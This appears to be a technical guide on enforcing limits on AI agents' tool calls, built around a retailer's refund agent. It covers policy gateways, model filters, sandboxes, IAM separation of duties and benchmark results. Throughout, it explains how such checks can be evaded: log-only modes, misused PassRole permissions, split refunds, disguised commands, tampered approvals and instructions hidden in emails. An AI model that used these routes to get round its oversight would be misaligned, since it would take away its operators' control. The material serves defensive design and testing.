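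Plain Cedar evaluates each request separately, so two $400 refunds on the same order can both pass. AWS addresses this with Dogwood, a policy language that adds conditions on what the agent has already done. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes conditions that check whether something happened within a period, count how often it happened, or keep a running total.

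These rules are easy to get wrong when an agent makes several calls at once. Suppose a policy caps total transfers at $5,000 and three transfers of $2,000 arrive together. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requested transfers, makes it deny the third.

AWS can't apply its formal analysis to a set of policies that includes conditions on history, which is why it built a separate language instead of extending Cedar. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes further limits. A condition can cover at most the past 24 hours, and only within one session. The calling software, which developers normally write, chooses the session's identifier, and each new session starts with an empty history. Adding or changing a rule about history also ends open sessions, which resets their running totals to zero.

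#### Who could switch the gateway's check off

The policy engine takes effect through a setting in the gateway's configuration, which AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* documents. Anyone with permission to edit that configuration, often including the developers, could detach the engine or put it into log-only mode. The agent can't do this unless its account has the same permission.

### A filter on every model call

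A model provider can run a filter on all the text that enters and leaves its models. Such filters typically check for toxic or sensitive content, attempts to get the model to break its rules, and instructions hidden in documents that the model reads. Amazon's version is Bedrock Guardrails, which an organisation can impose across its accounts.

The filter covers every agent that uses the provider through those accounts, including one that a team built quickly and never connected to the gateway. It is much less useful for enforcing business rules. Microsoft notes that classifiers often receive text without information about which tool is about to run or how sensitive the data is. A polite request for a $700 refund contains nothing toxic or deceptive for a general-purpose filter to detect.

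Filters also rely on estimates, so they miss some attacks and block some honest customers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends using such checks to flag doubtful cases, and warns against relying on them alone to prevent anything that must never happen automatically.

A firm rule can still use a filter's estimate as one input. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* describes conditions that use a guardrail's score, such as the likelihood that a message is an attack, when the engine evaluates a tool call. The retailer could forbid refunds above $100 whenever that score exceeds a set threshold. The engine will apply the threshold consistently, although the score itself may be wrong.

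The provider or whoever administers the company's account could switch the filter off. Developers may also be able to bypass it without help from either, by moving the agent to another provider's model or to one on the company's own servers.

### The operating-system sandbox

A sandbox limits what an agent's process can reach, regardless of what the agent's code or model does. OpenShell, an open-source system from NVIDIA, runs agents in sandboxes. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes four layers of protection.

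OpenShell restricts file access with Landlock, a Linux kernel feature. The policy lists the paths that the agent may read or write, and the kernel refuses access to the rest. Another kernel feature, seccomp, blocks operations that could help a program escape the sandbox or read another program's memory. A supervisor outside the sandbox receives each outgoing connection request, checks the destination and the program making the request, and denies anything that the policy doesn't list. The agent holds only placeholder credentials, and the supervisor's proxy substitutes the real key when a request goes to an approved destination.

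Code that ignores OpenShell's proxy can't connect to anything, because the sandbox has no other route to the network. This is the biggest difference from Microsoft's toolkit, where code that ignores the hook runs unchecked. If the refund agent's code still contained an old password for a payment service that wasn't on the list, the agent couldn't use it from inside the sandbox. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, this guarantee depends on the cluster's networking software to enforce the restrictions, and NVIDIA tells operators to verify that it does.

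NVIDIA's promotional page *Which sandbox runtime enforces filesystem boundaries that prompt injection cannot bypass?* (2026) argues that no instruction to the agent can change the file limits, because the kernel applies them below the level at which prompt injection works. The kernel doesn't process prompts, so the argument is sound, but a manipulated agent can still misuse whatever the policy allows. NVIDIA's own best-practice guide warns that every permitted destination is a possible route for leaking data.

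The refund agent needs access to the payment service, and once it has that access, the sandbox is poorly suited to checking individual refunds. An operator can set rules for web requests in OpenShell that, for example, let the agent read an order but not delete it. For ordinary web services, these rules cover the request's method and address, but a refund's amount is usually in the body. If a destination the agent can reach has no such rules, the agent can send it any request. Even with rules in place, OpenShell only logs violations until an operator turns on blocking.

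Nobody can relax OpenShell's file and process limits while a sandbox is running, but someone who can create sandboxes can start another with looser limits. Operators can change the network rules at any time, and a new destination they approve stays approved until someone destroys the sandbox. A developer who runs OpenShell on a personal laptop is also its operator, so OpenShell protects the laptop from the agent but doesn't separate any duties.

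### The tool or database

The payment service can refuse a refund itself. It has the real order date and a record of earlier refunds, so it doesn't depend on the model for either. It can also check requests from every source, including the call centre's script and a nightly job that never passes through the gateway.

HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent with this kind of protection behind a gateway. Code at the gateway reads the user's login token and issues a second token that gives access only to the data of that user's organisation. The policy engine then checks the tool call. Finally, Amazon's Lake Formation service limits which database rows and columns each user can read. Even if the gateway's policy were too loose, a query could return only the data that the user is allowed to see.

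The database can enforce row-level limits for each user only if it receives the user's identity. Many applications connect through one powerful account, so every query appears to come from the same user and the limits can't separate one customer from another.

The tool has little information beyond its own work and doesn't receive the conversation, so it can't check whether the customer asked for a refund or the agent misread a complaint. The team that runs the service could switch off the check, so the limit is safe from the agent's developers only if another team runs the service.

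### Close to the effect, or at one checkpoint?

OpenAI advises companies to place controls "as close as possible to the effect they limit". Payment systems should enforce spending thresholds, code repositories should block unsafe changes, and network controls should keep sensitive data from going to unapproved destinations. AWS accepts that checks written into tools are more robust than prompts, but it prefers a single checkpoint outside the agent and the tools because scattered checks are hard to audit and manage. AWS sells such a checkpoint. Neither company offers measurements that compare the two designs.

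For the refund limit, OpenAI has the better argument. One service pays all refunds, and it holds the dates and totals needed to apply the rule. A check there also applies to every refund request, however it arrives.

Some rules, however, govern actions that take effect in more than one place. A rule against emailing outsiders after reading confidential records involves two tools, and neither has a record of what the agent did with the other. A gateway that keeps a session's history can connect the two calls. In another example, from OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within the payment system's limits, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Only a check with information about the assigned task could stop the renewal.

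Where to put the check also depends on the number of tools. A retailer with one payment service can put the rule in that service and test it. If the retailer instead has 60 tools from a dozen teams and several outside suppliers, it may not be able to add rules to all of them. A gateway is then the practical place to decide which agents may call which tools.

OpenAI supports gateways as well as checks in the tools, and says that no single layer can determine that an action is safe. The retailer could enforce the refund limit in both places, and the stricter limit would apply. If the payment service's limit is $600, a developer who raises the gateway's limit from $500 to $5,000 raises the effective limit only to $600. One drawback is that a legitimate increase needs two changes. Staff also have to find out which check refused a customer, so OpenAI recommends letting operators see which boundary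 blocked a task.

OpenAI also suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before somebody or something else must make an independent decision. If the payment service limits only the amount of each refund, small refunds could add up without any such decision, so the service also needs to cap the total for each order.

| Place | What it can check | What it misses | Who could switch it off |
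|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Meaning and context, but only if the model complies | False claims, and it can't block a call | Developers; a persuasive message may have the same effect |
| Library in the process | Tool calls and any context the program supplies | Calls that avoid its hooks | Developers, or an attacker who controls the process |
| Gateway | Arguments, login tokens, the time and recent session history | Calls by other routes, and false arguments | Anyone who can edit its configuration |
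| Provider's filter | Text entering and leaving the provider's models | Business limits, and models from other providers | The provider or account administrator; developers who can change provider |
| Operating-system sandbox | Files, programs and network destinations | Whether a permitted request is appropriate | Whoever creates or operates the sandbox |
| Tool or database | Its own records, whatever the route of the request | The conversation and what happens in other tools | The team that runs it |

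## Who should be able to change each control?

Wherever the retailer puts the refund check, somebody can change it. Control of the check involves several powers, and some combinations are dangerous for one person to hold. For example, an engineer who can both approve and publish a rule can raise the refund limit to $2,000 without anyone else's agreement.

The table below assigns each power to a role at the retailer. It assumes that the head of customer service decides the limit, platform engineers run the gateway, and the security team is the policy owner.

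| Power | Who should hold it | Who should not |
|---|---|---|
| Write a proposed rule | Developers, customer service or security staff | No restriction, because a proposal has no effect until someone approves it |
| Approve a rule | Policy owner | The rule's author |
| Publish an approved rule | An automated release account | Any individual, outside emergencies |
| Attach the policy engine to a gateway | Platform team | Developers |
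| Switch enforcement on or off | Platform team, with the policy owner's agreement | Developers |
| Grant an exception | Policy owner | The person who asked for it |
| Read the logs | Developers, security staff and auditors | Staff who don't need customers' details |
| Delete the logs | Audit team, after a fixed period | Anyone whose actions the logs record |

Developers can safely write rules, and they are often the best choice because they know which inputs each tool receives. Permissions to attach the engine and to switch enforcement on or off are easier to overlook because using them doesn't change the policy's text. An auditor who reads only the policy will find the $500 limit intact even if the gateway has stopped applying it.

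### The refund agent's permissions on AWS

AWS customers use the platform's identity and access management service, IAM, to control who can change what. An administrator gives each role a list of permitted actions, and any person or program that takes on the role can perform them.

AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* describes two roles. The gateway uses the Gateway Execution Role to consult the policy engine and call the tools, while administrators use the Resource Management Role to set everything up. These roles separate the gateway's permissions from the administrators', but they don't divide duties among the administrators. Anyone with the Resource Management Role can create, change and delete both gateways and policies, so they could raise the refund limit or detach the engine that applies it.

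The retailer can split the Resource Management Role in two and give developers a separate role. This split assumes that AWS also hosts the agent. The action names below come from AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore*.

| Role | Main actions it gets | Actions it should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | UpdateAgentRuntime, to release new agent code; GetGateway, GetPolicy and ListPolicies, to read the settings | Anything that creates, changes or deletes a gateway, tool connection, policy engine or policy |
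| Policy owner | CreatePolicy, UpdatePolicy, DeletePolicy, ManageResourceScopedPolicy and InvokeGateway | UpdateGateway, UpdateAgentRuntime and PassRole |
| Platform | CreateGateway, UpdateGateway, CreateGatewayTarget, UpdateGatewayTarget, CreatePolicyEngine and PassRole for the gateway's own role | CreatePolicy, UpdatePolicy and DeletePolicy |

Developers may object to losing control of "targets", the gateway's connections to tools. Adding a target is fairly safe, because the engine denies calls to a new tool until a rule permits them. Changing an existing target is riskier, because a developer could connect the refund tool's name to different code, and the rules that mention that name would still permit the calls.

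The policy owner's list includes InvokeGateway, the permission that callers use to reach the gateway. Anyone who creates or updates a rule needs it, because AWS checks the rule against the gateway's actual tools. If the gateway accepts AWS credentials from callers, a policy owner could loosen the refund rule and then request a refund under it. Using the automated release account in the first table avoids this, because no person then needs both permissions.

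The ManageResourceScopedPolicy permission lets its holder write rules for specific gateways, while ManageAdminPolicy allows rules that cover every gateway. A central security team could hold ManageAdminPolicy and forbid refunds above $2,000 on all gateways, while the policy owner for the refund agent sets the everyday limit.

AWS notes that these two permissions mainly control the kind of rule a person can write, not which gateway it applies to. To stop a policy owner from interfering with other teams' rules, the retailer should also restrict CreatePolicy to a named engine, and UpdatePolicy and DeletePolicy to named policies. Otherwise, someone who can't write a company-wide rule might still be able to delete one.

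#### Who can start log-only mode

AWS has two log-only settings. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, CreateGateway and UpdateGateway set the mode for the whole engine, while CreatePolicy and UpdatePolicy set it for a single rule. The engine's setting takes precedence. Under the split above, the platform team could therefore stop enforcing every rule without editing any of them, and the policy owner could stop enforcing an individual rule.

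Putting a single rule into log-only mode can make the policy looser or stricter. If the retailer does this to the rule that forbids refunds after 90 days, a $300 refund on a 120-day-old order goes through. If it does this to the rule that permits refunds under $500, the agent can't issue any refunds, because no active rule permits them.

Auditors could easily mistake a log-only rule for an enforced one. AWS's sample list of policies includes a log-only rule whose "status" is "ACTIVE", which means only that the rule exists and is ready for use. A separate field, "enforcementMode", shows whether the engine enforces it.

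The sample command in AWS's *Update existing gateway with Policy Engine* sets the login arrangements, the execution role, the policy engine and its mode together. An engineer who needs the UpdateGateway permission to fix a login problem can therefore also turn off enforcement. AWS defines two conditions, PolicyEngineMode and PolicyEngineArn, that might let an administrator allow updates only if the right engine stays attached and enforcing. However, AWS's reference doesn't list either condition beside UpdateGateway, so the retailer should test them before relying on them.

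Wildcards can grant the same power by accident. AWS's *Prerequisites to set up a gateway*, written for the preview release, includes a sample permission that allows every action with "Gateway" in its name. That includes UpdateGateway, and therefore the switch to log-only mode, although the sample doesn't mention policies.

#### The right to pass a role

PassRole lets a person assign a role to an AWS service, which then acts with that role's permissions. The platform team needs PassRole to give the gateway an execution role, because the gateway can't call the refund tool without one.

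Developers also need PassRole to update the agent, since the agent runs under its own role. If that permission also covers the gateway's role, a developer could assign the gateway's role to the agent. The agent could then call the refund tool directly, with no policy check.

Neither of the two restrictions in AWS's sample permission prevents this. One limits PassRole to the AgentCore service, which runs both agents and gateways. The other limits it to roles with "BedrockAgentCore" in their names, which could include both roles. The retailer should name the one role that developers may pass. It can also restrict the gateway's role so that only the gateway can use it, as the preview guide's sample does.

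### Policy in its own repository

IAM can restrict who makes a change, but it doesn't check whether a second person approved it. A policy owner with the UpdatePolicy permission can raise the limit alone. Many companies add a second person's approval through a repository, which stores files and a history of every change.

AWS advises customers to keep their policies in version control "alongside infrastructure code". That gives auditors a history of changes, but the people who maintain the infrastructure code may also be able to approve policy changes. A repository can require different reviewers for different folders. A separate repository provides stronger separation because the retailer can put another team in charge of its settings.

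Suppose a developer wants to raise the refund limit from $500 to $600. With a separate repository, the change could proceed as follows:

1. The developer edits a copy of the policy and submits the edit as a proposal. The main branch, which holds the official version, is protected, so nobody can edit it directly.
2. Automated tests try refunds just below, at and above the new limit, along with one on a 120-day-old order.
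3. A required reviewer from the security team approves the proposal. The repository doesn't count the author's own approval, and it cancels earlier approvals if the author edits the proposal again.
4. The release system signs the approved version, so that any later alteration can be detected.
5. The release account checks the signature and publishes the policy. In normal operation, no other account has permission to create, update or delete policies.

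The last step is essential because developers who can still edit the live policy through AWS's website can skip the approval required in the repository. The retailer can detect such edits by comparing the live policy with the repository's copy every night, and alert the security team to any difference.

The gateway's configuration needs the same protection, because it determines whether the engine is attached and enforcing. The tests, the list of required reviewers and the release system's instructions need it too. A developer who can remove the security team from the reviewer list can get a colleague to approve the next change. Repository administrators can often override branch protection or turn it off, so the agent's developers shouldn't be administrators.

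This arrangement is a dynamic form of separation of duties, since security analysts can both write and approve rules, but not the same ones.

### How Cedar Analysis helps an approver

In the bulk-discount example described earlier, an added condition that looks stricter lets a 73-unit order of limited-edition products qualify for a discount. AWS compares the two versions with Cedar Analysis, which reports a result for each action. It marks refunds as "equivalent", meaning the edit hasn't affected them, and bulk discounts as "more permissive". An approver who sees this can then ask the author whether the retailer meant to discount limited-edition products.

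The retailer could also use the result to decide who reviews a change. A colleague could approve a change that leaves every action equivalent, such as a tidier wording of the same rule. Any change marked "more permissive" would go to the policy owner. AWS offers the comparison as an open-source tool, so the retailer can run it on every proposal.

Cedar Analysis can also find conflicting rules. In another AWS example, one rule permits Gold customers to receive refunds under $100, while another forbids refunds under $500 to Gold and Platinum customers. Each looks reasonable alone, but the forbid rule takes priority, so the permit rule has no effect. An approver who saw only the new permit rule would probably miss the conflict.

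AWS doesn't force authors to act on these findings. *UpdatePolicy* describes two validation modes, one that rejects an update if the analysis finds a problem and another that accepts it anyway. The person or program making the update chooses the mode, so the retailer should set its release account to reject updates with findings, and require the policy owner's approval to change that setting.

Comparing the text of two policies won't reveal a switch to log-only mode, so the approver also needs to see the mode of the engine and of each rule.

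### Enforcement from a higher account

The developer, policy-owner and platform roles are all in one AWS account, so an administrator of that account can rewrite them. A company can prevent this by setting a control from another account, where the application's administrators can't change it.

AWS lets a central team apply Bedrock Guardrails, which filter model calls, across a company's accounts. The feature became generally available on 3 April 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). The team creates a filter in the company's management account, which governs its other AWS accounts, and saves a numbered version. It then writes an organisation policy that names that version and attaches the policy to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account.

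AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* requires the filter to belong to the management account and to be a numbered version, which can't be changed, rather than a draft. If someone edits the draft, the filter in use stays the same until an authorised person saves a new version and updates the organisation policy. The management account can delegate the organisation policy to another account, so a security team can manage it without full control of the organisation.

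Account administrators and developers can add their own filters. Suppose the organisation's filter blocks attempts to manipulate the model, the account's filter blocks card numbers, and the refund agent's filter blocks requests for legal advice. All three apply to each of the agent's model calls. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), written during the preview, explains that if the filters contain the same control, the strictest setting applies. Developers can therefore make the filtering stricter but not looser.

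The filter's coverage depends on the organisation policy. Whoever writes the policy can exclude particular models, and must set up a filter for each AWS region where the company uses models. Another setting determines whether callers can choose which parts of their input the filter checks.

Central control can also spread a mistake. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that a malformed filter identifier makes every Bedrock call fail across the accounts the policy covers, and recommends starting with a few accounts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* says a wrong identifier can also leave filters unenforced. The central team should therefore check that ordinary calls still work and that the filter blocks a test message.

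These filters check text, so they can't enforce the $500 limit. The retailer can get similar protection for the limit by putting the gateway, its policy engine and its credentials for the payment service in an account that only platform and security staff administer. The agent can run in the developers' account and call the gateway over the network. An administrator of the developers' account then could not change the refund policy.

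#### Google and Microsoft

Model Armor, Google's filter for prompts and responses, lets a company set minimum requirements called floor settings, but individual projects can go below them. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* explains that a project's settings override conflicting ones from the folder or organisation above it, and that a project can disable inherited settings altogether. Changing floor settings requires the Floor Setting Admin role, so a company that wants to enforce its minimum should withhold that role from application teams.

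Google's floor settings also set a minimum for the templates that developers use to configure the filter, and Google rejects a new or edited template that is less strict. This restriction matters because Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* states that a template named in a request takes priority over the floor settings. The page also warns that requests continue without screening if Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error.

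Microsoft takes a different approach in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. A central team defines the minimum filters for model deployments, and Azure Policy, Microsoft's compliance service, scans the deployments and reports any that fall short. Developers choose a filter through a setting on the deployment, as Microsoft documents elsewhere, so a weak filter could remain in use until someone sees the report and corrects it.

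Microsoft lets only Owners and Resource Policy Contributors create these requirements, which apply to a subscription (a billing and management unit) or a resource group within it. If the refund agent's developers are Owners of their subscription, they can edit the requirements that apply to them. Microsoft also allows custom policies to be set on a management group, which can cover several subscriptions and would be a better place for rules that developers shouldn't change.

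| Product | How it applies the company's minimum | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Filters each covered model call | Administrators of the organisation policy |
| Google Model Armor | Checks templates against the floor; filters model calls where the project has turned this on | Anyone with the floor-settings role on the project |
| Microsoft Foundry | Scans deployments and reports violations | Owners and Resource Policy Contributors |

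AWS provides the strongest separation of the three because the application team can't remove the central filter from its own account. Google's design gives teams more room to handle unusual cases. A company using Google's platform can get closer to AWS's level of separation only if it controls the floor-settings role in every project.

### Exceptions and emergency access

Suppose a manufacturer recalls a $650 heater on a Saturday, and hundreds of customers ask the retailer for refunds. The refund agent refuses every request because of the $500 limit. The retailer could put the engine into log-only mode, but the agent could then refund anything. The retailer could instead raise the limit to $700, but the higher limit would apply to every product.

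A narrow exception is safer. The policy owner could permit refunds of up to $650 for that heater until Monday night. Cedar rules can use the current time, so the exception can be written to expire automatically. The product code should come from the order record, not from the model. This exception wouldn't help customers who bought the heater more than 90 days ago, because the forbid rule would still block their refunds. The policy owner would have to change that rule too, or let staff handle those refunds.

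Every exemption needs an owner, a reason and an end date. Microsoft lets companies exempt whole resource groups or single deployments from its filter requirements, and suggests exemptions for test environments and older systems. Microsoft's documented steps don't include an end date, so the company would need its own reminder to remove the exemption.

Emergency access is for cases in which even a narrow exception would take too long through the normal process. It temporarily gives one person a power they don't usually hold, such as publishing a policy without prior approval. It should include three safeguards:

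- The access ends automatically, perhaps after two hours. AWS recommends conditions that limit when people can use a permission, which could enforce this.
- The system tells a second person as soon as someone uses the access. That person doesn't have to approve the change, but can ask about it and reverse it.
- The policy owner reviews every change on the next working day, and either puts it through the normal process or undoes it.

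The review matters because ending someone's access doesn't undo the changes they made. If an engineer raises the limit to $5,000 and their access expires at midnight, the limit is still $5,000 the next morning. The release system should restore the last approved policy when the access ends, unless the policy owner has accepted the change.

The retailer could let one person tighten a rule immediately, with a review afterwards, but require a second person or emergency access to loosen it. If a security analyst wrongly cuts the limit to $100, some customers will wait for refunds that staff can pay later, but if someone wrongly raises it, the retailer may never recover the money.

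Some emergency permissions have to be in place beforehand. AWS customers can encrypt a policy engine with their own key, and if the key becomes unusable, the normal actions for listing and reading policies stop working. Administrators can still use four "summary" actions to see which engines and policies exist, and AWS tells customers to grant permission for these in advance.

Frequent use of emergency access suggests a problem with the normal process. If engineers use it every Friday, either approval is too slow or the refund limit is wrong.

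### The cost in delay and staff

Deciding on a rule usually takes much longer than publishing it. AWS applies a policy change within a few seconds. Google tells administrators to allow a few minutes for new floor settings to take effect, and Microsoft tells them to allow up to 30 minutes for a change to its filter requirements. If a refund rule waits two days for approval, publishing it adds very little to the delay.

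Testing can take even longer. AWS recommends collecting days or weeks of real traffic in log-only mode before choosing a threshold for rules that depend on a filter's estimate. A fixed limit such as $500 needs less observation, because test cases can show exactly what it allows. AWS also counts how many real requests a log-only rule would have decided differently, which helps the approver judge how disruptive the rule would be before enforcing it.

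If the retailer makes 10 policy changes a week and each takes 20 minutes to review, reviews take a little over three hours a week. Keeping an approver available at all times takes far more staff time. A week has 168 hours, so having one approver always on duty requires at least five people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. An on-call rota needs fewer people, but they have to answer calls at night.

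Absences also increase the minimum size of each team. If only one person can approve policies, changes stop when that person goes on holiday, and developers will start asking for emergency access. With a deputy for the policy owner and another for the platform engineer, the retailer needs four people who don't build the agent. The same four can cover all its agents. The retailer can also reduce waiting by requiring their approval only for changes that loosen a rule or turn off enforcement.

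## How much do external checks reduce harmful actions in tests?

Having a separate team control the policy takes staff time and delays changes, so it is worthwhile only if the check stops harmful actions. In published tests, external checks stop most attacks, including many that succeed when prompt instructions are the only defense. They also tend to block some legitimate actions, and both effects depend heavily on the test's design.

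### From no check to a sandbox

Jing used 313 cases to test an agent that runs commands and changes files on a Windows computer. Of these, 54 were ordinary tasks and 74 were openly dangerous operations. In another 122, the agent disguised a forbidden operation so that a check might miss it, and in 31 it tampered with an action or its approval after the check. In the last 32, Jing broke part of the system, for example by removing the policy file, to see whether the system would refuse to act.

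Jing set the test cases in advance and ran them against eight versions of the system. The main results concern the disguised operations. Jing excluded five of the 122 because they could never have run on the test computer, and counting them would have wrongly credited the gate with blocking them.

| Version | Successful attacks, out of 117 | Ordinary tasks refused, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
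| Text-matching gate | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full policy layer | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| Full policy layer and sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

The text-matching gate checks each command for forbidden patterns. The full policy layer adds several features at once, including structured requests, in which the agent fills in named fields instead of writing a command. The results therefore can't show which feature stopped the extra 15 attacks. Only the sandbox changed in the last step, so its effect is easier to isolate. The policy layer stopped 79 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the sandbox stopped 27 of the remaining 36.

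The 7.7% is partly a prediction. Jing used a program to estimate how the sandbox would respond to each attack, then ran 94 of the attacks on a copy of the real system. Of these, 66 gave a usable result, and five of those took effect, a rate of 7.6%. The close match is mostly luck, because the program had predicted 3.0% for the same 66 attacks, and none of the five attacks it predicted would take effect were among the five that did.

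Those five were also less serious than they seem from the rate alone. In three, the agent deleted files inside its own working area. A fourth result was unreliable because of leftover files from the agent. Only one was an escape from the sandbox.

Jing then repeated the real test with the sandbox off. Of the 88 attacks that ran properly both ways, 45 were refused with the sandbox on but executed with it off, and none did the reverse. This confirms that the sandbox makes a large difference, even though the program was poor at predicting individual cases.

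The policy layer's 30.8% doesn't apply directly to the refund agent. Someone can write the same computer command in many ways, and a pattern may miss some of them. A refund request has a field for the amount, so it is hard to disguise 620 as a number below 500. The retailer's gateway should miss fewer attacks of this kind, though it can still fail in other ways, such as when it lacks a fact the rule depends on.

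#### Other results from the same cases

At first, the system blocked 61.3% of attempts to alter an action or misuse its approval. This rose to 90.3% when the component that carries out actions also compared the file with the approved version just before running it. The added comparison had no effect on the disguised operations, because nobody altered them after approval.

The results for openly dangerous operations look worse. Jing reports that the "false allow" rate fell from 100% with no check to 23.0% with the sandbox. These percentages appear to be based on the 74 openly dangerous cases, which would mean the complete system still allowed 17 of them.

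The scoring may be part of the explanation. The gate can allow an action, deny it or ask a person. Jing counts every request to a person as an allowed action, because a manipulated agent might approve its own requests. The actual system denies any request that goes unanswered. A company whose staff answer these requests carefully should therefore see fewer harmful actions than the headline figures show.

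#### The assumption of separation

Jing assumes that the attacker can't change the gate, the policy or the log. An accident during testing showed how much this assumption depends on the sandbox. When Jing first ran the attacks with the sandbox off, two of them reached the live system and deleted a protected file. A monitor detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file and excluded attacks that could do this from the next run.

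The system refused to act in 87.5% of the fault cases, which include a missing or corrupted policy. Jing didn't test what happens when someone publishes a valid policy with looser rules, so the experiment measures how well the check works but not whether the separation of duties holds.

### The comparison with prompts

In the prompt-only test mentioned in the first section, Jing had each of the three models judge a sample of 150 cases five times and took the majority answer for each case. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of the 59 disguised attacks in the sample (89.8%), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash let through 56 (94.9%) and GPT-6 Astra let through all 59.

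These figures are hard to interpret because Jing counts a request for approval as permission, even though the prompt told the models to require approval for dangerous actions. A model that asked about every dangerous action and waited for an answer, as instructed, would have a 100% failure rate. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of its calls across the whole sample.

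Under the same rule, the score leaves out some of the inconvenience of confirmation prompts. DeepSeek's model asked for confirmation in 62.7% of its calls on ordinary tasks, yet its score shows no refusals. In practice, a person would have had to answer each request.

The external check was scored by the same rule but tested on more cases, with 117 disguised attacks instead of 59 and 54 ordinary tasks instead of 30. Jing therefore treats the comparison as indicating only the direction of the difference. The difference in samples is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as that between 7.7% and 89.8%, but the scoring rule could account for part of it.

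The models were also inconsistent, however one scores a request for approval. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, they gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases. The gate gives the same answer whenever the action and the policy are the same. If the retailer tests a $620 refund once at the gateway and sees a denial, it can expect the same denial tomorrow, while a single successful test of a prompt provides much less assurance.

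### Why a rule engine can score zero

Microsoft found that 26.67% of attacks got past prompt-only rules in a test with 60 prompts. The rate for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit was 0.00%, according to mosiddi.

The first percentage covers only the 45 of the 60 prompts that asked for something forbidden. The project's *Benchmark* file records 12 violations among them. Those 45 prompts were 15 direct commands, 15 attempts to talk the model out of its rules, and 15 false claims of authority or urgency. The other 15 prompts were legitimate, and neither approach refused any of them.

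Microsoft's comparison appears to have used a simulated language model. According to *Benchmark*, the prompt-only version "simulates an LLM", and its average response took 0.02 milliseconds, far too little time for a real one. The file also describes the simulation as catching about 80% of direct violations but only about 30% of attempts to override its rules. The 26.67% may therefore reflect the simulation's design more than any model's behavior.

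Simulation can still be useful if researchers disclose their assumptions and vary them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) runs real enforcement code against a simulated model, and publishes the formula for the chance that the model obeys a malicious instruction:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = −1.1 + task adjustment + attack strength − effect of the prompt

The paper sets the effect of a safety prompt at 1.5. For an attack of strength 2 and no task adjustment, the chance of obedience is 71% without the safety prompt and 35% with it. This apparent halving of the risk follows from the choice of 1.5. To address this, the paper tries 200 random sets of assumptions and provides a program that estimates the values from a real model.

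The toolkit's 0.00% is simpler to explain, because the engine in the test allowed only database queries that read data and access to files in one folder. The 45 forbidden prompts fell outside those limits and the 15 legitimate ones fell inside them, so the engine only had to apply its rules correctly. Those rules didn't take into account any persuasive story in a prompt.

The retailer could get the same result by having 45 customers ask for refunds above $500, each with a different excuse. The gateway would refuse them all. That would be a useful test of the rule, but it would miss a customer who gets two $400 refunds on one order. A read-only policy would be useless to the retailer, because issuing a refund changes a record. It needs a policy that separates good changes from bad ones, which is harder than forbidding all changes.

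The toolkit's figure also may not be separate evidence. *Benchmark* calls the engine it tested the Agent Control Plane, and the project page for *Agent Control Plane* advertises the same two percentages, so the figures probably come from a single test.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to admit a tool and then whether to allow each use of it. The system made the right decision in all 20 test scenarios, eight of which had several steps. The researchers caution that they designed the scenarios alongside the rules, so the result shows that the code matches the specification but not how much of real use the rules cover.

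In one comparison, researchers gave the same facts and complete rules to a logic program, ordinary Python code and a language model, and all three scored 20 out of 20. When the researchers removed the rules about combinations of actions, performance fell substantially. In this test, having the right rules and facts mattered more than which kind of system applied them.

### Results on public benchmarks

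Public benchmarks avoid some of this problem because the people who build a defence don't write the attacks. In AgentDojo, agents carry out tasks such as making payments and booking travel, while an attacker hides instructions in emails, web pages and other material the agent reads. AgentDyn uses a similar setup with longer tasks, and its legitimate tasks often require the agent to follow instructions from outside sources, so a defence can't simply block everything from those sources.

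*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares its policy engine with several others on both benchmarks. A language model drafts the rules for each policy from tool descriptions, examples of ordinary tasks and records of earlier failures. A solver then searches for any situation in which the rules would violate a stated safety requirement, and an administrator reviews the result. Once the policy is in use, a model extracts facts about each tool call, such as whether an address came from an untrusted email, and ordinary code applies the rules to those facts.

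The rival systems differ widely in design. For example, Progent (2025) limits which tools an agent may call and with what inputs, while CaMeL (2025) separates the user's trusted instructions from untrusted data and restricts where that data can go. The table gives results for agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| System | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | AgentDyn: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed without an attack |
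|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.1% | 87.8% | 8.6% | 76.7% |
| ActGov | 0.0% | 75.5% | 0.7% | 60.0% |
| Progent | 0.8% | 81.6% | 1.4% | 21.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 20.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With CaMeL, no attack succeeded on AgentDyn, but the agent didn't complete any tasks. Progent did better than ActGov on ordinary AgentDojo tasks and let through only a few attacks there, but it lost most of its usefulness on AgentDyn.

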